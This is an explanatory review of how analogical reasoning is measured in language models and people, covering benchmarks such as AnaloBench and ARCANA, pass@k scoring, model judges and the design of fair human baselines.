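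The paper describes the collection as both 340 pairs and 340 stories. The figure of 340 stories fits its other numbers, 47 clusters averaging 7.2 stories each. GPT-4 expanded each sentence into versions of about 10 and about 30 sentences.

In the first task, the model saw one story and had to choose the most analogous of four others. These are the percentages of correct answers, where guessing would give 25%:

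| | 1 sentence | 10 sentences | 30 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.0 | 72.5 | 73.3 |
| GPT-4 | 89.1 | 66.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 2 70B | 71.8 | 51.2 | 31.5 |
| Claude 2 | 68.2 | 30.2 | 25.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.3 | 46.4 | 30.8 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that story length is a particular problem for models. This was clearly true of the weaker models, which were close to guessing on the longest stories, but the evidence for GPT-4 is less convincing. GPT-4 scored 6.9 points below people on the shortest stories and 12.6 points below on the longest, although the paper's introduction gives the second gap as 28.8. The human score for the longest stories comes from only 30 items, so it could be off by about 16 points in either direction. It is also based on the joint answers of three people who had discussed their disagreements.

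The human annotators reported that the 30-sentence versions of the stories were easier to match than the 10-sentence ones, because the extra details helped them tell the candidates apart.

The second task is closer to a real search. The model received a bank of 200 stories and had to list the ten most analogous to a given story. With one-sentence stories, 42.9% of GPT-4 Turbo's first three choices were right. This fell to 6.5% with 10-sentence stories and 3.9% with 30-sentence stories, the same as the researchers' "random" baseline. Claude 2 started at 10.2% and fell to about 5%.

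Part of the collapse may be unrelated to analogy. The prompt used the list "1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10" to illustrate the answer format, and the models tended to return exactly that list when the task was hard. Longer stories also increased the total amount of text, with the whole bank growing from about 4,000 tokens to 110,000. Ye and colleagues tried to separate story length from total text by giving Tulu 2 fewer stories when the stories were longer, but its accuracy was close to chance in most conditions, and they call the result inconclusive. Nobody tested people on the task because it would have taken too much reading.

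McGovern and colleagues found that newer models are much better at ranking short lists. Their test used only 20 candidates, a tenth as many as AnaloBench, so it doesn't show how well these models would search a large bank of long stories.

### False matches and missed matches

A solver can also find a source that is plausible but wrong. *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?* (Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam, 2026) gives the example of a drone maker that wants to charge customers by the flight hour instead of selling them drones. Razors and blades may come to mind first, since both businesses bring in regular income. But razor companies make their profit on blades, while the drone maker would have to pay for spare parts and repairs itself. A better source is Rolls-Royce, which keeps ownership of some of its jet engines and charges airlines for each hour of use.

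Most experiments can't detect this kind of error because they offer only one relevant source. Sen and colleagues offered two: the radiation story, in which the doctor splits the rays and brings them together again, and a story about dolphins that illustrates survivorship bias, the mistake of judging only by the cases that survived to be counted. The solver then got either a problem about a factory's supplies, which matched the radiation story, or one about a pilot study in a human resources department, which matched the dolphin story.

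The participants were 199 students at a French business school, and each worked on one problem. Eight models, including GPT-4, DeepSeek V3 and o3-mini, attempted each problem 16 times with a hint and 16 times without, for a total of 512 responses. The hint was that one of the stories could help, but it didn't specify which one.

Sen and colleagues recorded whether each solver claimed to have used a story and whether it was the right one. This gives two possible errors. A false match is a claim to have used the wrong story, and a missed match is a failure to use the right one. The usual measures are

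precision = right matches / (right matches + false matches)

recall = right matches / (right matches + missed matches).

The students' results without a hint were as follows:

| | Right matches | Missed matches | False matches | Wrong story left alone | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation story | 3 | 45 | 4 | 55 | 43% | 6% |
| Dolphin story | 13 | 46 | 0 | 48 | 100% | 22% |

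So most students overlooked the stories. With a hint, their precision was 70–75% and their recall 20–40%. All the models except Mistral 7B reached 100% recall with a hint, but most made more false matches than people did. Some reasoning models equalled or came close to human precision. Sen and colleagues conclude that models are good at retrieving possible analogies and people are good at rejecting bad ones, so companies might have models suggest analogies and people choose among them.

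Perfect recall is weak evidence of understanding, because a solver who claimed to have used both stories every time would have 100% recall and 50% precision without understanding either problem. The researchers suspect that the hint may have led the models to produce an analogy whether or not one fitted. They also asked the models afterwards whether they had used either story, which encourages them to say yes, and a model's report of what it used may not be accurate.

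Precision is also hard to interpret when models get no hint, because most then scored near zero on both measures. A model that never claimed to use a story would make no false matches, but its precision would be undefined, and a chart could easily show that as zero.

Given the same hint, the reasoning models solved 60–100% of the problems, while students solved 9% of the factory problems and 37% of the others. GPT-5 graded the answers by comparing them with the intended chain of causes. Its grades matched earlier human grades on 82% of people's answers and up to 93% of models' answers, so it was probably less reliable at grading people's answers. Long answers may also score higher because they have more chances to mention each step. The models had also almost certainly read about the radiation problem in training.

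Some models falsely matched "targeted beams" to "targeted training programs", which share little more than a word. The reasoning models more often built an argument. A recurring one was that the doctor splits one beam into several, so the company should replace its single training programme with a different one for each department, because no single programme suits them all. This is coherent and might even be good advice, but it doesn't address the actual flaw, which is that the pilot study used a biased sample. A manager would find this kind of false match harder to spot than one based on a shared word.

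A tester could separate these abilities by running each new problem in four versions:

| Stories in the prompt | Hint that a story may help | What the version tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | Whether the solver can do without an analogy |
| Right and wrong | No | Whether it notices the right story |
| Right and wrong | Yes | Whether it chooses the right story and maps it |
| Wrong only | Yes | Whether it leaves a useless story alone |

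The last version matters most for models that tend to agree with the prompt. The tester should judge the answers rather than rely on the solver's report of what it used.

### Ten analogies for the same sentence

In a test of invention, the solver has no list of sources. *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* (Liu, Dubova and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people completed the sentence "a floating balloon is like ___ because ___". Novices tended to name other things in the air, such as a kite. Geoscientists usually named something that rises for the same reason, such as warm water in a cold sea.

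One good answer to such a question could come from memory, so it also helps to know how many different sources a model can suggest. *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models* had its ten models each write ten analogies for every sentence. For a sentence beginning "Don't judge a person", for example, the models repeatedly used books and quiet rivers as sources.

The study measured variety in two main ways. The first was the average distance between the ten answers' embeddings. Ten answers form 45 pairs, so this is

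D = (1/45) Σ (1 − cos θᵢⱼ),

where θᵢⱼ is the angle between the vectors of answers i and j. A score of 0 means that all ten vectors point the same way. The full diversity score also included two measures of how much the wording varied. The most varied of the commercial models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged .49 when the prompt asked for creative and diverse domains. It is hard to say whether that is high or low, as the researchers acknowledge, and two analogies about rivers can be some distance apart just because they use different words.

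For the second measure, GPT-4o-mini sorted each set of ten answers into clusters by domain. The researchers report an average of only about two clusters per model, even with the prompt that asked for diversity, and 3.5 for the most varied model, Grok 4.5. Their detailed results for the five smaller, openly available models are somewhat better than that. These are averages over the three sets of sentences, with quality scored from 1 to 5:

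| | Clusters, plain prompt | Clusters, diverse prompt | Quality, plain prompt | Quality, diverse prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.3 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.0 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.6 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 3.9 |

The figure of "about two" therefore describes the plain prompt. Asking for diversity added roughly one domain for most of these models and lowered quality by between a third and a half of a point. Changing how the models choose their next word produced the same trade-off. With one method, Mistral's diversity score rose from .33 to .53 while its number of clusters rose only from 1.97 to 2.27, so much of the extra variety was probably in the wording. Another method raised Llama's diversity score to .61 but cut its quality to 1.08, close to the lowest possible score. Nonsense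 can therefore get a high diversity score, so a tester should always report a measure of quality with it.

The main finding, that models reuse a few domains, is plausible, but the experiment probably exaggerates it. The published prompt asks for a single sentence, so the ten answers seem to come from separate runs in which the model couldn't see its earlier answers. A person who forgot each answer before giving the next would repeat themselves too, and the study has no human comparison. A model asked to list ten analogies from ten different fields in one answer might do much better.

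The number of clusters also depends on how broad they are. GPT-4o-mini was instructed to prefer abstract domain names, so it could put a river, a storm and a forest under "nature". People agreed with its sorting in 95% of the cases they checked, which shows that it followed the instructions well but not that the clusters were the right size for measuring invention.

### What people and models take from a source

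A random source can push a solver away from familiar domains. Liu and colleagues tested whether this makes ideas more original. They asked 140 people and seven models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, to invent features for ten products, such as a backpack or a car. In one condition, each product came with a random source of inspiration, such as a cactus or an orchestra, and the solver had to describe a property of the source and turn it into a feature of the product. In the other condition, the solver had to identify a user need and propose a feature to meet it.

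People and models produced 1,400 ideas each. o3 rewrote them all as short product descriptions that didn't mention the source, so that style and length wouldn't reveal who had written an idea. About ten people then rated each idea from 1 to 5 for originality, feasibility, usefulness and whether it deserved investment.

The random source raised the originality of people's ideas from 2.57 to 2.93, a gain of .36. The effect for the models was .48 lower, which implies a loss of about .12. The models' ideas were still more original than people's in both conditions, and o3 had the highest average with a random source, 3.83.

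Distant sources worked better than close ones for both people and models. For o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 together, the random source made almost no difference overall (.02), but it added .12 points for the more distant half of the pairings and .24 for the most distant tenth. The last figure comes from only about ten pairings. Liu and colleagues suggest that these models already come up with fairly remote ideas without help, so only a very remote source adds anything.

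People and models also seemed to use the sources differently. Given a pickle, many people proposed a car with bumpy green paint, while a model proposed tiny capsules of brine that would seal scratches. Given a cactus, people put thorns on the backpack to deter thieves, while a model gave it spines that collect water from the air. Liu herself scored all 1,400 ideas on a scale from 1 (copies only the look of the source) to 5 (carries over only a mechanism or a way of organising things). People's ideas mostly scored near the low end and the models' near the high end.

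This is the reverse of what the older story tests would suggest, where GPT-4 often preferred surface similarity and people didn't. But the task was very different because it only asked for a property of the source, so green paint was a good answer. Also, a single person who knew the purpose of the study gave all the scores. An automatic check gave some support, since people's ideas contained more words for things one can see, touch or do, but the difference was small (3.11 against 3.07).

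Liu and colleagues consider several explanations:

- **Effort.** People may not have tried very hard. To explore this, the researchers told several models to answer like a lazy human who doesn't think too much. The answers became shorter but stayed mostly structural. When told to answer like an artist who notices appearances, the models proposed green cars too. This shows that instructions can change what a model takes from a source, but not how hard the participants had tried.
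- **Knowledge.** Experts find structural analogies more easily in their own field. The sources came from so many fields that nearly everyone was a novice in most of them, whereas the models had read about all of them.
- **Experience.** People have seen and tasted pickles far more often than they have read about how pickling works. Models know them mainly from text, which often explains uses and processes. In line with this, people blind from birth list fewer visual features of objects and more of their uses.

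These explanations could all be partly right. The experiment can't show which are, because it recorded only the final ideas, not those that people or models considered and rejected.

The models' ideas are also weaker evidence of mapping than the word "structural" suggests. The cactus backpack carries over one function, collecting water with spines, rather than a system of relations that have to fit together. The raters were members of the public, who could judge whether the backpack sounded useful but probably not whether the spines would collect enough water to drink.

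### Language models as judges

Liu and colleagues used human raters partly because language models tend to favour machine-written text. In the diversity study, by contrast, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, identified the domains, clustered the answers and scored their quality. The reported human check covers only the clusters, so the evidence for a trade-off with quality depends on that model's scores alone.

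In *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026), Shen, Druckmann and Zou provide some evidence of how well such judges work. They had models look for solutions to scientific problems through analogies with other fields. Model judges scored the analogies for structural depth, distance between domains and novelty, and agreed with people up to 88.6% of the time on distance and up to 75.7% on novelty.

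Distance is easier to judge than structural depth, because anyone can tell that an orchestra is far from a protein without checking any relation between them. Scores for structural depth ranged only from 7.06 to 8.60 across all the methods and models, even though the new method found analogies two to three times as distant as the baseline's. The distant analogies may have been just as deep, or the judges may have given similar marks to anything that read like a good explanation.

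A tester can check whether a judge is evaluating the relations in an analogy by giving it a sound analogy and a copy with one causal relation reversed. If the judge gives both the same score, it isn't checking the relations.

It also helps to score each stage separately. *Teaching Through Analogies* (2026) describes a system that finds a source, lists the matching parts, and then writes an explanation, which another model evaluates. It uses scientific analogies from SCAR, for which people have written down the correspondences. A tester can therefore see whether a bad explanation came from a bad source or from a good source with the wrong pairs.

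### Scoring a generated analogy

A checklist like the one for metaphor readings works here too, but a new analogy has no answer key, so the tester has to check the facts. Suppose two models have to explain why vaccinating most of a town against measles also protects people who aren't vaccinated. The first compares the town to a forest:

> Measles spreads like a forest fire. Each burning tree ignites its neighbours. If foresters cut down enough trees, the fire runs out of fuel before it reaches the rest.

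The second compares it to a savings account:

> Immunity is a town's savings account. Every vaccination is a deposit, and every outbreak is a withdrawal. As long as the balance is healthy, everyone is safe, even those who paid nothing in.

Found and invented analogies are clear, sound convincing, and link distant domains. The tester first lists the correspondences, then checks whether each relation holds in the target.

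| In the source | In the target | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| A burning tree ignites trees near it | An infected person infects people they meet | Yes |
| A felled tree can't burn or pass on the fire | A vaccinated person rarely catches or passes on measles | Nearly always |
| A fire dies out if each burning tree ignites fewer than one other on average | An outbreak dies out if each case causes fewer than one other on average | Yes |
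| A deposit raises the balance | A vaccination raises the number of immune people | Yes |
| The balance protects family members who paid nothing in | Immunity in the town protects unvaccinated people | Yes |
| A withdrawal lowers the balance | An outbreak lowers the number of immune people | No, because people who recover from measles are immune |

The savings analogy gets two of the three relations right, but a simple count understates the mistake because the third relation explains how the balance changes over time. The two correct relations are also barely connected. The forest analogy shows how the protection works, but nothing about a bank account explains why one person's deposit should stop an infection from reaching someone else.

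The third step is to test an inference that the model didn't mention. A fire can still sweep through trees that stand close together, however many the foresters have felled elsewhere. So measles should be able to spread in a school where many children are unvaccinated, even if most of the town is immune. This is true and useful to know. The savings account analogy implies that a town will be more vulnerable to measles just after an outbreak, as a family is after an expensive emergency. That is wrong, because an outbreak leaves fewer people who can catch measles.

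Even a sound analogy has limits, and a good answer should state them. For example, clearing a strip of forest has no simple equivalent in a town, because people, unlike trees, move around. The tester can ask the model where its analogy breaks down and give credit for a correct answer.

The last step is to search for earlier uses of the analogy. The search should cover the relation as well as the words, since an older text may compare epidemics with burning grassland or describe the same mechanism without using the word "analogy". Earlier uses of the forest analogy are easy to find, because epidemiologists have compared outbreaks with forest fires for decades. The analogy is sound, but it isn't evidence that the model invented it. Even if a search finds no earlier use, the analogy may not be new. The tester should score soundness and novelty separately, so that an original mistake doesn't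 get the same total as a correct analogy that someone else thought of first.

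## Comparing a model's score with people's

Whether solving half the items on an analogy test is impressive or poor for a model can depend on how well people do. Testers often give people the same items, but seldom under the same conditions. Chen and colleagues published enough detail about ARCANA, a benchmark they released in October 2026, for a reader to redo the comparison and see how much the conditions matter.

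### Melting ice on a grid

ARCANA uses the format of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC's rules mostly concern shapes, colours, positions and counting. The rules in ARCANA's 200 tasks come from things in the world, such as melting ice, pulleys, or rings that slide down a column and stop where their holes fit. The thing in the world is the source and the grid is the target, although Chen and colleagues call the thing in the world the "target". Each task has three to five examples and one or two test grids.

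In one task, teal cells stand for ice, red cells for hot water and blue cells for cold water. Ice melts only if it touches hot water, so teal cells that touch only blue ones stay teal. When ice melts, it and the hot water both become cold water, and the total number of cells stays the same. For example, if a container four cells wide holds eight red cells with four teal cells resting on them, the answer has twelve blue cells, which fill three rows.

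The solver can't carry over everything they know about ice. Real ice floats and melts slowly in cold water, but neither fact applies in the grid. In one related task, ice melts only in sunlight, and in another, it melts only if no glass above it blocks the light. The examples have to show the solver which relations matter.

A solver could also find the answer without thinking of ice, by noticing that teal next to red turns blue and that the count stays the same. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this for their most abstract task, which represents Kepler's second law (the line from a planet to the sun sweeps out equal areas in equal times). Anyone who notices that the number of purple cells never changes can solve it without knowing any astronomy. A tester could measure how much the source helps by shuffling the colours, making the ice orange and the hot water green, so that the rule stays the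 same but the colours no longer suggest water.

### The scores

The human participants were 80 undergraduates at Chinese universities. They drew their answers in an online editor and submitted each one once. At least six people attempted each task, for a total of 1,659 responses. Of these, 58.35% matched the correct answer exactly, and another 10.61% contained only small slips. At least two people solved 93.5% of the tasks.

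Four models each attempted every task twelve times. They received the grids as tables of numbers in all twelve attempts, and in six of them they also received images and a prompt asking for a real-world analogy. The main results count a task as solved if any of the twelve answers was right. An appendix gives the share of individual answers that were right.

| | Solved at least once in twelve attempts | Right per attempt | Right per attempt, allowing small slips |
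|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 48.33% | 17.03% | 18.86% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29.19% | 8.57% | 13.12% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 18.66% | 4.39% | 6.46% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.18% | 1.71% | 2.23% |
| People | – | 58.35% | 68.96% |

The four figures in the first column fit a total of 209, with 101, 61, 39 and 15 solved. They can't be percentages of 200 tasks, because each task would count for 0.5% and 48.33% isn't a multiple of that. The 209 are probably test grids, since some tasks have two. In a separate comparison with people, Chen and colleagues count by task, and their figures imply that GPT 5.2 solved 98 of 200, or 49%. The discrepancy hardly changes the result.

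### What twelve attempts do to a score

The first column is a pass@12 score, the share of tasks solved at least once in twelve attempts. If a solver has the same chance p of solving a task each time, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With twelve attempts, a 5% chance becomes 46% and a 20% chance becomes 93%.

A pass@12 of 48.33% is therefore consistent with any success rate per attempt from 5.4% to 48.33%. If all the tasks were equally hard for GPT 5.2, the formula would give p = 5.4%. If the model always solved 48.33% of them and never solved the rest, its rate would be 48.33%. The actual rate was 17.03%, so on the grids that GPT 5.2 solved at least once, it was right in about four attempts out of twelve on average.

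Chen and colleagues conclude that even the best model scored 10 percentage points below people, with a 95% interval from 3 to 17. They are right that people did better, but this comparison gives the model twelve attempts and each person one. With one attempt each, the gap is 41 points. The interval covers only the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, not the effect of the unequal number of attempts.

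The nearest human equivalent of pass@12 would pool several people's answers. About eight people attempted each task, and for 93.5% of the tasks at least two of them succeeded. GPT 5.2 solved 48.33% of the tasks at least once in twelve attempts. This comparison is still inexact, because the eight people know different things, while all twelve runs of the model have the same gaps in knowledge.

A tester who has already run many attempts can estimate the score for any smaller number. If c of n attempts at a task were right, the estimate is

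pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen attempts are wrong. For a task solved in four attempts out of twelve, pass@1 is 33% and pass@3 is 75%.

Pass@k is useful when something can pick out the right answer, as a proof checker can in mathematics. In ARCANA, only the graders knew which of the twelve grids was correct. But a model could check a rule against the examples, and Chen and colleagues built a system, ConceptSIR, that does this. It suggests real-world sources, writes a program for each, runs the programs on the examples, and revises them.

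ConceptSIR solved 9 of 17 tasks with one run per task. GPT 5.2 solved 7 of them at least once in twelve attempts, but was right in only 21% of single attempts. People were right 61% of the time. The gap between people and models therefore depends on how a tester runs the model. But the evidence for ConceptSIR is weak, because Chen and colleagues favoured tasks that the models had already done badly on. Some of those low scores were probably bad luck, so retesting with any method would tend to produce higher scores.

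### What else differed

The number of attempts is only one of the differences between the two tests:

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Coloured grids | Numbers, with images in half the attempts |
| Preparation | A tutorial and a practice puzzle about gravity | A written prompt, which mentioned analogy in half the attempts |
| Drawing the answer | An editor that can copy, mirror and rotate shapes | Writing out every cell as a number |
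| Effort | Up to 120 hours, with a bonus for each correct answer | Each model's default reasoning setting |
| Failures | Excluded people who failed the practice puzzle | Counted missing and broken answers as wrong |

Knowledge of the source also affects the score. Only one of the six people who attempted the Kepler task solved it, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the others may have forgotten the law. Kepler appears many times in models' training data, which probably gives them an advantage. They probably have a similar advantage on a task about the mobile game Candy Crush, since people differed widely in whether they recognised the game, while GPT 5.2 described it correctly.

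People made small slips much more often. A participant might draw an object falling into water but forget to erase it from where it started. Accepting such answers raises the human score by almost 11 points and GPT 5.2's score per attempt by less than 2, so the gap grows from 41 points to 50. Gemini 3 Pro's score per attempt rises by half.

One author alone decided what counted as a slip, so nobody could measure agreement between graders. The rule allowed one or two wrong cells that didn't affect the transformation, but the author accepted a slip by Gemini that moved the top of a stack of cups one column to the right across 13 rows. The strict scores avoid this problem because they require an exact match. A second grader who didn't know which answers came from people would make the lenient comparison more convincing.

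When the models received only numbers, the prompt didn't include the colours the numbers stood for. In the ice task, for example, the input showed 2s turning into 1s where they touched 6s, with nothing to suggest water. The other prompts added the colours, the images and a request for an analogy all at once. With these prompts, GPT 5.2 did slightly better per attempt (18.18% against 15.87%) and Gemini slightly worse (7.97% against 9.17%). Because all three additions were made together, their separate effects can't be determined from these results.

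Some differences between types of task look large but can rest on very few tasks. For example, there are only two electric clock tasks, and Gemini solved both with images and neither without.

The format can matter far more than this, enough to decide whether a model scores above or far below people. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested models on ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler grid puzzles about ideas such as inside and outside. OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1% when it received the grids as numbers and 5.6% when it received them as images. People, who always saw images, solved 73%. Both o3 and people had one attempt per puzzle.

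The models' reasoning settings may have affected their ranking on ARCANA. Chen and colleagues left each model on its default setting, and over twelve attempts at a task, GPT 5.2 used an average of 571,000 tokens while Claude Opus 4.5 used 169,000. Claude's low score may therefore partly reflect how little it reasoned. Long and colleagues' results on letter strings show that the amount of reasoning can make a real difference to a model's score.

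### A right grid and a right analogy

ARCANA's score counts correct grids, but it is supposed to measure analogy. To test how closely the two are related, Chen and colleagues asked people what each puzzle reminded them of. They counted an answer as a valid analogy if it expressed the puzzle's main rule. After excluding grids with small slips, they found a correlation of φ = .391 between giving a valid analogy and producing a correct grid, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. The odds of a correct grid were about 26 times higher with a valid analogy than without one.

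These figures fit two different sets of counts. In the first, about 955 of the 968 correct grids came with a valid analogy, but so did about 380 of the 515 wrong ones. In the second, only about 370 of the correct grids came with a valid analogy, and hardly any of the wrong ones did. Chen and colleagues explain that people who find the analogy can still make mistakes on the grid, which fits the first set. If that is right, a wrong grid is weak evidence of whether someone found the analogy. If the second set is right, the same is true of a correct grid. Either way, the grid score measures mapping only indirectly.

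The models' results show the same separation, since a model can recognise the source but fail to draw the result, or draw the right result without naming the source. Gemini 3 Pro named a valid analogy for 183 of the 200 tasks, more than GPT 5.2's 159, but solved far fewer. Grok 4.1 Fast named one for only 29 tasks but solved more than 29.

Someone can name the source without mapping it, though. "Melting ice" correctly describes three tasks with different rules. A better question would ask which part of the grid corresponds to the heat, or what would happen if the hot water ran out first.

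Beger and colleagues asked o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to state the rule along with the answer grid, and compared each rule with the one the puzzle's designers intended. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the colours that appear least often, sort their code numbers, and take the second smallest. This rule fits all the examples and gave the right answer, but it doesn't depend on where the colours are in the row.

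About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy can make models look better at humanlike abstraction than they are. The difference between o3 and people is probably real, but its size is uncertain because another 19% of people's correct grids came with a rule that was missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those rules had been unintended, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. People also saw colours instead of code numbers, so they couldn't have used Claude's trick.

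With images, by contrast, accuracy understated how often the models found the intended rule. When o3 could run code, it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but drew the right grid for only 29.2%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. Many errors came from misjudging the grid's size or an object's position.

### Why a newer score doesn't settle the question

Newer models have overtaken the ones tested on ARCANA. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). In Beger and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 had solved about 23% of that benchmark's public tasks per attempt at medium effort. The test conditions differed, but those differences can't explain such a large gap. Astra would very probably do much better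 on ARCANA than any of the four models that Chen and colleagues tested.

Nobody seems to have published that result, and ARC-AGI-2 isn't a good substitute. Chen and colleagues found only two public tasks in ARC and ARC-AGI-2 that, like their own tasks, have an explicit real-world source. A model could therefore solve nearly all of ARC-AGI-2 without ever mapping a familiar thing onto a grid.

A high score may also depend partly on a familiar format. Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits in the grids with symbols such as ! and &, which left every rule unchanged. On the original ARC, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. On ARC-AGI-2, it fell from about 23% to between 13% and 17%. They suggest that training on such puzzles had adapted the model to the digits. This test was preliminary and used an older model, but it would be easy to repeat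 with Astra.

A correct grid also shows only one use of a rule. *PotARCin* (2026), a benchmark by Beger, Yi and Mitchell, tests five uses of each rule and includes pairs of grids that break the rule in plausible ways. Someone who understands that ice melts only next to hot water should also be able to spot a grid where the ice has melted next to cold water.

Such combined scores can be low even when a solver's understanding is consistent. A solver who is right 90% of the time on each of five independent questions gets all five right only 59% of the time. *PotARCin* therefore includes a comparison with repeated questions of the same kind.

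### Choosing and testing the people

A human baseline is the score that people get on the same test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends testing a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, and giving them the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools as the models. ARCANA's undergraduates are not a representative sample of such adults, and neither are the two research assistants who provided ARN's human scores.

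The best sample depends on the claim. Comparing a model with people in general requires a representative sample, but a claim about mapping requires people who know the source, because someone who has never heard of Kepler's law can't transfer it. After the test, the tester can ask both people and models about each source, and analyse separately the tasks whose source questions they answered correctly.

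Instructions can give people or models an advantage that is easy to miss. To pass ARCANA's practice puzzle, people had to type the word "gravity", which told them that the grids represented things in the world. The models got no such hint in half their attempts. Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf warn in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) that such extra context makes a test easier for people and distorts the comparison.

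Paying people for correct answers, as Chen and colleagues did, makes low effort a less likely explanation for mistakes. Low effort is a bigger concern with participants who received course credit, such as Ichien and colleagues' students. A model's nearest equivalent to effort is its reasoning setting, so a tester should report the setting and the number of tokens used, and ideally test more than one setting. Comparing costs is also informative. ARCANA's human answers cost $6.93 per task, and GPT 5.2's twelve attempts cost $11.84.

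Testers should give people and models the same number of attempts and treat their failures alike. If a study excludes participants who misunderstood the task, it should also report the model's score excluding answers that were cut off or in the wrong format. On ConceptARC, Claude Sonnet 4's score rose from 60.2% to 72.5% when Beger and colleagues accepted correct grids in other formats.

A model and people can have the same average score but make very different mistakes, so the framework in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* compares errors and response times as well as accuracy. On ARCANA's three animal tasks, which require recognising a cat, a rabbit or a duck in any position, people scored 92%, while GPT 5.2 and Gemini each solved one of the three. Gemini also mentioned gravity in its analogies for 59 of the 200 tasks, sometimes when it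 was irrelevant to the puzzle. The word appeared 13 times in GPT 5.2's analogies and 7 times in people's.

A simple check is whether the tasks that people find hard are also hard for the model. This requires more people than comparing average scores does, because with eight responses to a task, the human score for that task could easily be off by 30 points. Even a close match in errors would only make a how-actually explanation more plausible.

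Many studies report too little for a reader to make any of these checks. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on benchmarks that combine images and text. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those mentioned a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, asks developers to state how the human test differed from the model's. It asks developers who have no human baseline to explain why and give another reference point, such as earlier models' scores. Analogy researchers could adopt both rules without changing their experiments.

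### Mitchell's case for borrowing from psychology

Melanie Mitchell, who helped create Copycat and is one of Beger's co-authors, argues that the field lacks adequate ways to measure machine cognition. According to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she sees AI as a kind of "alien intelligence" that researchers should study with the methods psychologists use for babies and animals. Researchers can't assume that those minds work like an adult human's either.

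In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a lecture from 2025, she sets out six principles:

1. Be aware of the tendency to see human qualities in other systems.
2. Doubt every explanation, including your own, and design controls for the alternatives.
3. Vary the test items to see whether the ability holds up.
4. Investigate how the system reaches its answers.
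5. Distinguish performance, the score on a test, from competence, the ability behind it.
6. Analyse failures, and publish negative results.

Her example for the second principle is Clever Hans, a horse in Germany that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. An official study in 1904 found no trickery, but it didn't rule out that Hans was getting the right answers without doing arithmetic. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then ran controls, which showed that Hans failed if the questioner didn't know the answer or if Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. The horse had been stopping in response to small changes in the questioner's expression.

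A second case shows how long this can take. In 2007, researchers reported that babies preferred a puppet that helped another climb a hill to one that pushed it down. In 2012, another group noticed that the climber bounced only after being helped to the top. When they made it bounce after being pushed down instead, the babies preferred the puppet that pushed it. The first team's lead author replied with new experiments in 2015, and in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference. Mitchell considers such exchanges essential and says they are too rare in AI; the dispute over shuffled alphabets is one of the exceptions.

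Her principles are sound, but to apply them to analogy, a tester must decide what counts as competence. Beger and colleagues compare a model's rule with the one people would find natural. That is the right standard for humanlike abstraction, which they set out to study, but it is too narrow for structure mapping in general. A rule that depends on the code numbers of colours misses the relations in the puzzle, but an unusual rule about how objects are arranged might capture them. A tester should therefore ask whether a rule still works when the irrelevant details change, as well as whether a person would have thought of it.

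### Failures that come from side demands

A side demand is anything a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. Babies under about nine months didn't search for hidden objects, so the psychologist Jean Piaget concluded that they didn't know the objects still existed. Many later researchers have argued that the babies do know, but forget the object or can't coordinate the search.

Language models can fail for similar reasons. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared easier and harder ways of testing the same abilities, including analogical reasoning. Models scored lower when the method demanded more, and the effect was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training data. Millière and Rathkopf apply the same argument to problems with shuffled alphabets, where the extra demand is counting. *On Benchmarking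 Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) also cites this work in its recommendations for comparing models with people.

The argument is a good reason not to treat every failure as a lack of understanding. But it could be used to excuse any failure, so anyone who makes it should test the demand separately. In the alphabet dispute, such tests supported the argument for some problems but not others. Hu and Frank's results also suggest that the argument is weaker for larger models.

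In ARCANA, the main side demand is producing the grid. The evidence that this matters is fairly strong for Gemini, which named many sources but solved few tasks. A task about candles on a cake shows more directly that finding the source was not the only obstacle. The four models never solved it, while five of six people did if small slips are allowed. Even when ConceptSIR had the right source, some of its programs fitted every example but failed on the test grid, including one that deleted the candles.

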